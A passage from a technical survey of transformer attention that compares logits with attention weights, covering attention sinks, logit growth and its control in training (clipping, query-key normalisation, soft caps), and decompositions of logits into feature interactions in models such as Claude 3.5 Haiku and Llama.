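Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, identified six heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 that come close to this condition. Gibson approximates each logit as a part that depends on the key's position plus a part, c(j), that depends on its token. Applying the softmax to the positional parts alone gives a set of weights p(j), which show how the head would spread its attention if every token were the same. After dividing out the positional parts, the denominator becomes

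D = Σ p(j) · exp c(j)

The weights p(j) sum to 1, so D is a weighted average over the tokens the head covers. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of D would be the variance of a single term exp c(j) multiplied by the sum of the squared p(j). For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, the standard deviation of D would be about a seventh of that of a single term. Heads that attend broadly and depend only weakly on content should therefore have stable denominators, while heads that focus on the last few tokens should not.

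To test this, Gibson put the word "the" at the query position in 1,000 web texts. The denominators of the six heads clustered around a central value, more tightly for some heads than for others. The three least stable heads give extra weight to common function words, whose frequency varies between texts, and program code produced outliers in two of them. Gibson then used the denominators from a single text to predict how the six heads together would affect neurons in the same layer. The median correlation with the true contributions was 0.95. This is encouraging, though it tests several approximations at once, not just the constant denominator.

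Raw logits in these heads can be compared across rows only for the same query word and after correcting for position, so Gibson's result doesn't show that a logit from "the" can be compared with one from "aunt". Nor does it give logits an advantage over weights, because when the softmax denominator is constant, a logit and the logarithm of its weight differ by the same amount in every row. Heads that spread their attention this widely are also the least useful for finding out which earlier word a model drew on.

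### Attention sinks in the weights and the logits

Most heads in the models that Gu and colleagues examined have an attention sink. They counted a head as having one if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. Sinks appeared in 99 per cent of heads in LLaMA3-8B, 97 per cent in Mistral-7B and 77 per cent in GPT2-XL. Replacing the text with random tokens lowered these figures only to 91, 75 and 70 per cent, so most of these sinks don't depend on meaningful text.

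Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to the part of the logit that depends only on the key's token. They expanded the logit, including the query and key biases, into four terms, as in the previous section. In the middle and later layers, the key-only term was much larger for the first token than for any other. This term raises the first token's logit by the same amount for every query, so it can't reflect a match with any of them.

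Ran-Milo and colleagues then intervened on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. Tokens in the second half of an input gave the first token an average weight of 0.563. Setting the query bias to zero, which removes the key-only term, reduced this weight to 0.251. That is still well above the 0.03 or so that an equal split would give, so other parts of the logit must also raise the first token's weight. Giving the first token the second position's encoding reduced its weight to 0.017, while erasing the token's identity left it at 0.561.

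In Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, sinks depend on the token and not just on its position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the special start token to position 8, a strong sink appeared there in both models. When they put an uncommon word at the start instead, Llama's sink almost vanished. Shared preferences also do not always dominate the logits. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) analyses a tiny one-layer image model, trained only on artificial images, in which the term for the match between tokens had 76 to 91 per cent of the logits' standard deviation across keys.

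Because a sink takes so much of the attention, a small change in its weight can greatly change the others. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.96, every other weight doubles, even if no other logit has changed. In the logits, the sink is a single column that an analyst can exclude. Only row-centred logits then need adjusting. Excluding a sink that is 6.1 above the row mean shifts the others by 0.02 in a row of 256 tokens, but by 0.68 in a row of ten.

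Dropping the sink's column may not be enough, however. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, plotted queries and keys from several models with sinks. The queries clustered near the first token's key, and the other keys lay away from it. If the queries share a direction in this way, that direction also contributes to their logits with all the other tokens, and dropping the sink's column doesn't remove that contribution.

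An input may also have more than one sink. *VisiPruner* (2025) removed the sink tokens from the image part of a model's input and ran the model again. The removed tokens had received 0.053 of the attention, and the weight on sinks in the text part rose by 0.051.

### Renormalising the weights without the sink

Users of attention weights can correct for the sink by deleting its weight and rescaling the others to sum to 1. *WISH* (2026) shows that this multiplies every remaining weight by 1 / (1 − the removed weight), which gives exactly the weights the softmax would have produced from the remaining logits. In the first section's example, deleting the sink's weight of 0.97 and rescaling brings the other weights from 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002 back to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, if the calculation uses the unrounded values.

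Some applied work already makes a similar correction. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide how much each token of a model's answer counts in training. It resets the weights of the first few tokens to the average and rescales the rest.

For comparing the other tokens in a row, then, the reply succeeds, and sinks are not a reason to prefer logits. But rescaling discards the total weight that those tokens received. Fu and colleagues show why this total matters. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output has the same form as in gpt-oss:

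output = (1 − a(sink)) × the average of the other value vectors, using the rescaled weights

The first factor scales how much the non-sink tokens contribute to the head's output. Suppose two rows each divide their remaining attention four to one between two tokens, but the sink's weight is 0.10 in one row and 0.99 in the other. After rescaling, the two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in both rows. In the original weights, the favoured token had 0.72 in the first row and 0.008 in the second, so its contribution to the output was 90 times larger in the first. Fu and colleagues use the average of this factor to score the importance of heads, and they find that many heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B contribute almost nothing to the output.

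Leaving the sink's column out of the logits also loses the sink's weight, since two rows that differ only in the sink's logit have the same differences among their remaining logits. To keep this information, an analyst can report the sink's weight separately or measure each logit relative to the sink's. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) uses the sink's log-odds, log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the sink's weight. This equals the sink's logit minus the log-normaliser of the other tokens, and is 2.2 for a weight of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99.

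The volume-control picture assumes that the sink itself adds nothing to the output. In support of this, Fu and colleagues found that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely affected performance. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds instead that the value vectors of sinks, though short, tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens, and argues that they cancel noise from tokens with small weights. If that is right, removing the sink from either signal also removes part of what the head adds to the residual stream.

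## Measurements of logit scale across heads, layers and training

Even without the offset and the sink, the differences among the remaining logits depend on how well each token matches the query and also scale with the lengths of the query and key vectors. These lengths vary between tokens, heads and layers and tend to grow during training.

### Length and angle

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

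s(i, j) = |q(i)| · |k(j)| · cos θ(i, j) / √d

Suppose the head dimension is 64, so that √d is 8. A query and a key that each have length 8 and have a cosine of 0.5 give a logit of 4. If one vector is twice as long and the cosine is 0.25, the logit is still 4. A large logit can therefore come from a high cosine, a long query or a long key.

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how query length and key length affect attention differently. A query's length multiplies its whole row of logits, so a longer query sharpens the attention, just as doubling the logits did in the earlier four-token example. A key's length multiplies one column, which changes how much attention that token gets from every query. *QUEST* (2026) describes a longer key as attracting more attention in general. This is true on average, although a longer key raises the logit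 only for queries less than 90 degrees away and lowers it for those more than 90 degrees away. The token gains on average because the exponential rises more for positive logits than it falls for negative ones. For example, the exponentials of 1 and −1 average 1.54, and those of 2 and −2 average 3.76.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* that queries and keys often have norms of 15 to 20 in heads of dimension 128. At those norms, a difference of 0.1 in the cosine changes the logit by 2.0 to 3.5, enough to give one token 7 to 34 times the weight of another. Once the sink is excluded, the cosines are small even for the best match. Chen and colleagues also compared the average query with the average key at four layers of three models. The cosine between them was −0.58 to −0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.61 to −0.72 in Ministral 3 8B, but between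 −0.15 and 0.07 in Qwen3 8B. The average raw logit is therefore well below zero in the first two models and close to zero in the third, which is one more reason not to compare raw logits between models.

These lengths are less fundamental than the logit, because a change of basis can alter them without changing what the head does. Saying that a head has long queries therefore describes its parameters, not its behaviour. Rescaling all of a head's queries by one factor preserves the ratio of two queries' lengths, but other changes of basis may not.

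Trained models use differences in the length of key vectors. Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between texts at the same position in language models with 190 million parameters, leaving the keys' directions unchanged. The standard model's loss rose by 0.188, equivalent to a 21 per cent rise in perplexity, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between. Dividing out the key lengths to compare only directions would therefore discard information that this model relies on.

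### Interference through layer normalisation

Query and key lengths also depend on parts of the residual stream that a head doesn't read. Most current models divide each residual-stream vector by its own length, up to a constant, before computing queries and keys. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* shows that this step couples otherwise independent kinds of information.

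Suppose a head matches tokens by position only. The part of a token's vector that encodes position has length 3, and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. After normalisation the positional part has length 0.6. If an earlier layer adds unrelated material that lengthens the rest from 4 to 6, the normalised positional part shrinks by about 25 per cent, to 0.45, even though the position information is unchanged. In a query token's vector, this shrinks every logit in the row and flattens the attention, while in a key token's vector it shrinks that token's logit relative to the others.

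The only way to avoid this interference is to keep the total length constant. The paper measured how closely a small transformer trained on addition problems does this. For the tokens that its heads attended to, 90 per cent of the lengths lay within 20 per cent of the head's median. The paper then added random noise to the lengths of queries and keys, and looked at rows in which one token had at least 95 per cent of the attention. With 11 per cent noise, 1 per cent of these rows switched to a different token. Noise on the query alone can't cause a switch, because it multiplies every logit in the row by the same factor. Heads that spread their attention were more sensitive to noise. Adding 1 per cent noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values in every layer reduced the model's accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, and most of that loss came from these heads. The noise was artificial and the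 model small, so the results limit how large the effect could be but don't show that it disturbs a real language model.

### Growth during training

Attention logits are usually small at the start of training. In the complex-valued networks of *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026), the product of query and key lengths is initially about 0.0001, so every row of attention weights is nearly uniform. Training has to raise the logits to around 1 before a head can weight some tokens clearly more than others, and sometimes they keep growing.

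Attention logits grew out of control in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this failure in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. The queries and keys became longer but not better aligned, so the larger logits did not reflect better matching. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that the cause is the logit's quadratic dependence on the parameters. If the query and key matrices both double, the logits quadruple.

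The first layer usually had the largest logits, and every run whose maximum there exceeded 10,000 diverged. Wortsman and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value. To separate the effect of large logits from that of a high learning rate, they imposed large logits on a network with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened when the maximum was about 1,000, and at 10,000 the network did worse than a model without attention or any other hidden layers.

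*QUEST* proposes a feedback loop that could drive such growth. If a token's content helps reduce the loss, training lengthens its key, and the token then gets more attention and more influence on later updates. This can also lengthen the related queries. The same head may therefore have larger logits everywhere later in training simply because its queries and keys have grown longer.

### Clipping, normalisation and soft caps

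Developers of large models now usually limit the logits in some way. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses a method called QK-Clip. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write out its rule. After each training step, the method takes the largest logit that a head has produced since the previous step and computes

γ = min(1, threshold / largest logit)

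In ordinary attention, QK-Clip multiplies a head's query and key matrices by √γ each, where γ is the threshold divided by the head's maximum logit. This multiplies every logit in the head by γ. The Kimi K2 developers used thresholds of 30 and 100. With a threshold of 100 and a maximum of 125, γ is 0.8, so a logit difference of 10 shrinks to 8 and the head's attention weights become more even.

Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (recounted in Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*). One successful run doesn't show how much of the stability came from clipping, and clipping has failed in smaller tests at high learning rates. It did not prevent instability in Anson and Aitchison's models of about 1 billion parameters at the highest learning rate they tried. *Musec* (2026)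 reports that MuonClip, the optimiser that includes QK-Clip, diverged at a learning rate of 0.5 on a small GPT-style model.

Query-key normalisation acts earlier, by controlling the lengths of the query and key vectors before the head takes their dot product. The original version, in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), replaces the dot product with the cosine. Cosines alone would make attention too flat, since they differ by at most 2. In a row of 1,000 tokens, the best-matching token could get no more than 0.7 per cent of the attention, so the method also multiplies the cosines by a scale factor.

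OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use a variant that scales each query and key to a length of √d and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. If all the gains are 1, the logit is √d times the cosine of the angle between query and key. In a head of dimension 128, it then can't exceed 11.3, and the limit rises to 45 if all the gains are 2. The gains are the same for every token, so they can't restore the differences in length that normalisation removes. When Tao and colleagues swapped the key lengths in a model of this kind, the loss rose by only 0.00012.

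Models trained without those differences seem not to need them. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, the normalised model had a lower validation loss than the standard one at 190 million parameters (4.10 against 4.19) and about the same at 7 billion (2.90 against 2.89). Their own design, which had the lowest loss at all five model sizes, passes each token's vector through sines and cosines at learned frequencies before forming queries and keys, so the vector's size affects the direction of the queries and keys. In such a model, the angle reflects the size of the input as well as the match, and the length-angle formula no longer separates the two.

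Logit scale can drift even with normalisation. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, describe a transformer for tables in which the learned gains and a separate query scale kept growing in the first layer of its main stack. The training loss stayed nearly flat, so the growth couldn't be detected from it. They removed the gains, kept one learned scale per head, and applied weight decay to it. Early in training, using bfloat16 instead of half precision also made the average scale in that layer about 30 times as large. Logits from a normalised model are easier to compare than unconstrained ones, but two layers can still have quite different ranges.

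Normalisation once seemed impractical for models such as Kimi K2 that use latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that these models can use normalisation by applying the gains on the query side and storing one extra number per token for each group of heads that shares keys. This slowed text generation by less than 2 per cent. They also compared normalisation with clipping in models of 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The normalised model had a lower training loss and a higher average benchmark score (46.33 against 44.75). In a separate test at a deliberately excessive learning rate, the clipped model broke down at step 884 while the normalised one continued to improve. Both comparisons used models far smaller than Kimi K2.

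Soft caps, which Google's Gemma 2 uses, replace each logit s with c · tanh(s / c), which can never exceed the cap c. This compresses differences between large logits more than differences between small ones. With a cap of 50, the logits 10 and 0 become 9.9 and 0, so their difference hardly changes. The logits 100 and 90 become 48.2 and 47.3, so their difference falls from 10 to 0.9. The row offset does affect the weights in such a model, because it determines how strongly the cap compresses the differences. Only the logits after the cap have the usual relation to the attention weights.

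### The maximum logit as a training alarm

Training engineers use the maximum logit to detect trouble. It has a clear advantage over the attention weight, which can show that attention has collapsed onto one token but not whether the logits are still growing. In a row of 1,001 tokens, a token whose logit is 20 above all the others already has a weight of 0.999998. If that gap grows to 2,000, the weight can rise by only another 0.000002.

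Large vectors can destabilise training even when the weights look normal. Anson and Aitchison point out that when training changes a query by Δq and a key by Δk, the logit changes by approximately

Δs ≈ (q · Δk + Δq · k) / √d

Query and key vectors with large norms amplify updates to each other. One way to control this is to lower the learning rate of the query matrix as the key matrix grows, and vice versa. Wortsman and colleagues found that logits also grow in a form of attention without softmax, so softmax saturation can't be the whole explanation.

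Large attention logits can also signal faults that start outside the query-key computation. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, studied small GPT-2 models that collapse because of rounding errors in low-precision training. They introduced errors at several places, some of them outside the query-key computation. In each case the query matrix grew rapidly before the collapse, and in one set of runs the attention logits reached 1.73 million. Correcting only the query and key gradients prevented the collapse, even though the original fault remained, but correcting the feed-forward gradients did not. They then built a controller that switches on query-key normalisation when the logits first cross a threshold. It rescued the runs they tested it on, and on plain GPT-2 the final losses were within 0.03 of those with normalisation throughout.

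No single maximum logit marks the onset of instability in every model. Wortsman and colleagues saw divergence above 10,000, while the Kimi K2 developers intervened at 100 or below. The maximum also includes any offset shared by a whole row, which softmax cancels, so a head whose logits all lie between 99 and 101 could trigger clipping even though its attention is spread quite evenly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the maximum logit did not rise steadily in its normalised model.

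The maximum logit is also awkward to obtain, because fused attention kernels don't write out the logits. Huang and colleagues instead track how the product of the query and key matrices changes during training. In one run with a deliberately damaged attention computation, this signal became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

### Putting two heads on one footing

An analyst who wants to compare heads needs to decide which differences in scale are meaningful. Consider two heads that read the same four tokens. Head B's logits are a quarter of head A's, plus 10:

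| Token | Logit, A | Logit, B | Weight, A | Weight, B | Centred, A | Centred, B | Divided by spread, both | Rank, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11.5 | 0.975 | 0.547 | 4 | 1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.25 | 0.007 | 0.157 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 9.75 | 0.001 | 0.095 | −3 | −0.75 | −1.18 | 4 |

Head B's raw logits are higher for every token only because of its offset, so they don't show that it matches the tokens more strongly. Taking differences between scaled logits cancels the offset. Token 1 leads token 2 by 4 in head A and by 1 in head B, so it gets 55 times as much weight as token 2 in head A and 2.7 times as much in head B. These differences preserve each head's selectivity and don't change when other tokens join the row. However, each difference describes only two tokens, so the analyst has to choose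 a reference.

Row-centring, as Lee uses it, avoids that choice and preserves the fourfold difference in scale between the two heads. But adding tokens to a row shifts its centred values, so they are harder to compare between short and long rows.

Dividing the centred logits by their standard deviation makes the two heads' values identical. This cancels the effect of the query vector's length, which is useful for seeing which tokens a head favours relative to the others in the row. It also hides that head A puts nearly all its attention on token 1 while head B spreads its attention over all four. Even a head whose logits barely differ would look just as selective. A sink can inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other tokens. The result also depends on row length, because no token can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean of n tokens,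 which is 1.7 in a row of four and about 32 in a row of 1,000. Using one standard deviation for the whole head, measured over many texts, would remove the difference in scale between heads but keep the differences between each head's sharp and flat rows.

Ranks discard the most information because they keep only the order of the tokens, so a near-tie looks the same as an overwhelming preference. But they are unaffected by offsets, query length and soft caps, except when rounding creates ties.

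All four methods can use the logarithms of the weights instead of the raw logits, with the same results unless rounding has turned small weights into zeros. The choice of scaling therefore matters more for comparing heads than the choice between logits and weights. Scaled differences seem safest for most questions about how much more heads attend to one token than another, because they have a fixed meaning. Standardised values and ranks suit questions about the pattern of attention alone.

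### Equal differences, unequal influence

Even a logit difference with a fixed meaning doesn't measure a token's effect on the model. Suppose the logit of token 2 rises by 1 in both heads. Its weight goes from 0.018 to 0.047 in head A and from 0.201 to 0.406 in head B, a change about seven times as large. For a small change, the weight moves by

Δa ≈ a · (1 − a) · Δs

A token's attention weight is most sensitive to its own logit when the token has half the attention, and the sensitivity is close to zero when it has nearly all or nearly none. In head A, token 1's logit is so far above the others that moderate changes to them barely affect the attention weights.

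*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a sharper softmax is more sensitive to small changes in the logits before they are divided by the temperature. Dividing by a lower temperature makes the same change larger in the final logits. Similarly, turning a key slightly changes its logit more when the query is longer. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, this can change which one the head attends to most.

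The change in weight then multiplies a value vector, whose size and direction the logits don't reflect. Later layers also normalise the residual stream, so the same output from a head has a smaller effect at a token where the rest of the stream has a large norm.

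## Explaining logits as sums of feature interactions

A logit is hard to interpret as a single number, but it is bilinear, so an analyst can split it exactly into terms that each pair a feature of the query token with a feature of the key token. This is the strongest argument for working with logits, because the terms may explain why a head attends to a token, and researchers can test the explanation by changing the features.

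### Multiplying out the dot product

Let x(i) and x(j) be the residual-stream vectors of the query token and the key token, and let W be the single matrix that combines the head's query and key matrices. Then

s(i, j) = x(i) · W x(j) / √d

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds two active features in each vector. The rest of the vector consists of a bias b, which is the same for every token, and an error e, which the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

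x(i) = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + b + e(i)

x(j) = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + b + e(j)

Here f and g are feature directions, and a and c are their strengths. Each vector has four parts, so multiplying out gives 16 terms. Four of them pair a feature with a feature, such as a₁c₁(f₁ · W g₁)/√d, and the other twelve involve a bias or an error.

Kamath and colleagues, who call this expansion QK attribution, describe a case with roughly this structure. A text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". On the query side, features for "Mary" interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, while the query-side bias interacts with name features on the key side. The table follows this pattern with invented numbers for one head's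 logit from the second "Mary" to "Sue":

| Query side | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: aunt's or uncle's name | Key: bias | Key: error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Aunt's or uncle's name | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |

If the "Mary" feature has a strength of 2, the "follows Mary" feature has a strength of 1, and one unit of each together contributes 1.5 to the logit, then their term is 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0. The 16 terms sum to the logit of 7.0.

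Layer normalisation complicates this a little, so Kamath and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation before they expand the product. The terms still sum to the logit for the given text. But removing a feature from the residual stream would also rescale the remaining terms, so a term's size only approximates the effect of removing it.

The weight doesn't split in the same way. If the log-normaliser of all the other tokens in the row is 5, "Sue" has a weight of 0.88. Removing the 3.0 term lowers the weight by 0.61, to 0.27, and removing the 1.8 term instead lowers it by 0.33, to 0.55. These two falls add up to 0.94, which is more than the whole weight, but removing both terms together lowers it by only 0.82. Each term's share of the weight therefore depends on what else the analyst has removed.

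Each term multiplies the token's odds by a fixed factor, which is about 20 for a term of 3.0 and about 6 for a term of 1.8. The log-ratio of two weights also splits into terms, because it equals a logit difference. Computing the terms requires the residual-stream vectors, the features and the matrices, so an analyst can't recover them from the logits or the weights alone. The logit's advantage is therefore its simple formula, which doesn't help someone who has only a table of logits.

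### QK attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers had used the expansion before. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) first finds the features involved in a behaviour and then interprets the attention that connects them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features and interprets each term as a rule that makes some output feature more or less likely.

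Kamath and colleagues applied this decomposition to a large commercial model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced which features on one token influence which features on another. They calculated each head's contribution to each link by multiplying the strengths of the two features, their alignment through the head's value and output matrices, and the attention weight. They then expanded the logits of the heads that contribute most and ranked the terms by size. The method uses attention weights to find the heads that matter and logits to explain where those heads attend.

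On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found that some heads first attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads record on the "Sally" token that it follows "Aunt". Later, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Their logits combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles.

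To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads that contributed most. They scaled the aunt-and-uncle features of "Sally" up or down only in the key computation of those heads. With the features removed, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They suspect that they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many.

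Another prompt asks what year the Second World War ended and offers three options, with the correct answer, 1945, as option B. The heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of the logit comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part comes from query features that are active when a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also added them to the tokens of option A or option C. These interventions changed the model's answer, and they regard the mechanism as validated. They could not determine how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

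In the third case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana", although they had guessed that the model would first work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. In "concordance heads", pairing yellow with banana raises the logit and pairing red with banana lowers it. "Discordance heads" have the opposite signs. On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of both groups. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Flipping an answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering.

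The model seems to use the same heads to check sums. When it checks whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers spaced five apart interacts with the feature for "5", again with opposite signs in the two groups. A negative term is as informative as a positive one here, but an attention weight near zero would not show that a particular feature pairing had caused it.

These interventions are good evidence that the named features affect attention and the model's answers, but weaker evidence for particular pairings, because scaling a key-side feature changes its terms with every part of the query, a whole column of the table. Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from "Sue" would lower the logit by 2.7, but only 1.8 of that comes from the pairing of the two name features. The tests also cover only a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often the largest terms give the right explanation.

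### Competition between tokens and shared terms

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one token's logit leaves out its competition with the other tokens. They can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every token in the row, but have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

How much a feature contributes to the advantage of "Sue" depends on which token "Sue" is compared with. Suppose the text also mentions Aunt Sally, and that "Sally" has the same parts as "Sue" except that it doesn't follow "Mary". Its logit is then 7.0 − 3.3 = 3.7, so "Sue" gets 27 times as much attention weight. The whole difference comes from the "follows Mary" column, because the aunt-and-uncle feature adds 2.7 to both logits. The logit of "Sue" is 6.0 higher than that of a word such as "visiting", which has neither feature, and the aunt-and-uncle feature accounts for 2.7 of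 that difference. The key-side bias adds 0.4 to all three logits, apart from small differences due to layer normalisation, so it cancels in the softmax.

A ranking of terms by size can therefore put a term at the top that has no effect on the attention weights, because every token in the row shares it. The remedy is to expand a logit difference instead of a logit:

s(i, j) − s(i, l) = x(i) · W (x(j) − x(l)) / √d

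The difference between the logits for tokens j and l is still linear in each vector, and any part that the two tokens share cancels. The analyst then has to specify which token to compare against, or use the average of the other tokens.

In *HeadVis*, a follow-up study at Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found further limits. They studied an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a boundary that was not apparent from the terms for individual examples.

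Luger and colleagues had more success with a head that attends to things that don't belong together. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from the first word of "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The largest term of that logit paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature that an earlier head had copied to the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A heat map of weights could not have explained this case, since "a" has nothing to do with either country. But the other 51 African countries they tried gave a median weight of only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries probably isn't the whole explanation.

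Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher logit than B. They examined only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.

### Contrastive covariances

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and leave errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid them by starting with a property that the researcher specifies. They collect queries together with two kinds of keys. The positive keys match the query in that property and the negative keys don't, while everything else stays the same as far as possible. They then compute

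ΔC = average of q kᵀ over positive pairs − average of q kᵀ over negative pairs

Each average is a d-by-d table of how the query's dimensions vary with the key's. Subtracting one average from the other gives ΔC and cancels whatever the two kinds of pairs have in common. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives matched directions in query space and key space, in order of importance. The number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of ΔC's squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies.

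Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with a known answer. A single head received 16 items, each with a label and two hidden codes, and a selector that shared both codes with one of the items. The head had to attend to that item and return its label. They varied the number of dimensions in each code and used heads of dimension 8 or 16. As long as the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each code. Beyond that point, the two codes shared dimensions within the head, and the estimates were wrong.

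They also swapped only the components of two items' keys that lie in the recovered directions. Swapping the components for both codes moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping components in random directions had a much smaller effect.

Lee and colleagues then studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the items in a list belonging to a requested category, such as fruits. Their method identified a single direction for each of five categories. In 1,000 test prompts, swapping components in the resulting five-dimensional space shifted attention, for example from fruits to animals, far more than swapping them in a random space of the same size. Some attention stayed on the original items, so these heads must also use something the method did not identify.

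The second application concerns how a model tracks which things belong together. Each prompt lists nine objects in nine lettered boxes, followed by a question about which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box by order (if the jam came second in the list, so did its box) or by the identity of the word "jam". Lee and colleagues found separate directions for these two mechanisms, usually two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for identity. Exchanging components in either space moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging components in random spaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect. The interpretation of the order space is less certain than that of the identity space, because boxes later in the list are also closer to the question, so some of the order dimensions might represent distance from the question.

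With these directions, Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. A logit is linear in the query, so it splits too:

s(i, j) = s_order(i, j) + s_identity(i, j) + s_rest(i, j)

In Lee and colleagues' example, the head relied more on identity than on order, though this could be because the identity space has more dimensions. The unexplained remainder was also visible for each token, an advantage over methods that report only the explained part. Where the two spaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever one the analyst removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because its space has fewer dimensions.

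The split also exposed partial errors. In the same example, one wrong box received a contribution for order and another received one for identity. Lee and colleagues remark that such mistakes might go unnoticed, especially after the softmax. Suppose the right box gets 3 from order and 5 from identity, while a wrong box gets 3 from order and nothing from identity. The wrong box then has less than 1 per cent of the right box's weight and would look blank on a heat map, even though the order mechanism gives both boxes the same score. The total logits of 8 and 3 and the logarithms of the weights wouldn't show this error either, so the analyst has to split the logit to see it.

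Each part also has its own row offset, so a large unexplained remainder might consist mostly of its offset and have little effect on the weights.

### Directions taken from the weights

Another approach gets the directions from the head's own matrices. The singular value decomposition of W yields pairs of directions, u on the query side and v on the key side, each with a strength σ. The logit is then a sum over these pairs:

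s(i, j) = Σ σ(k) (x(i) · u(k)) (v(k) · x(j)) / √d

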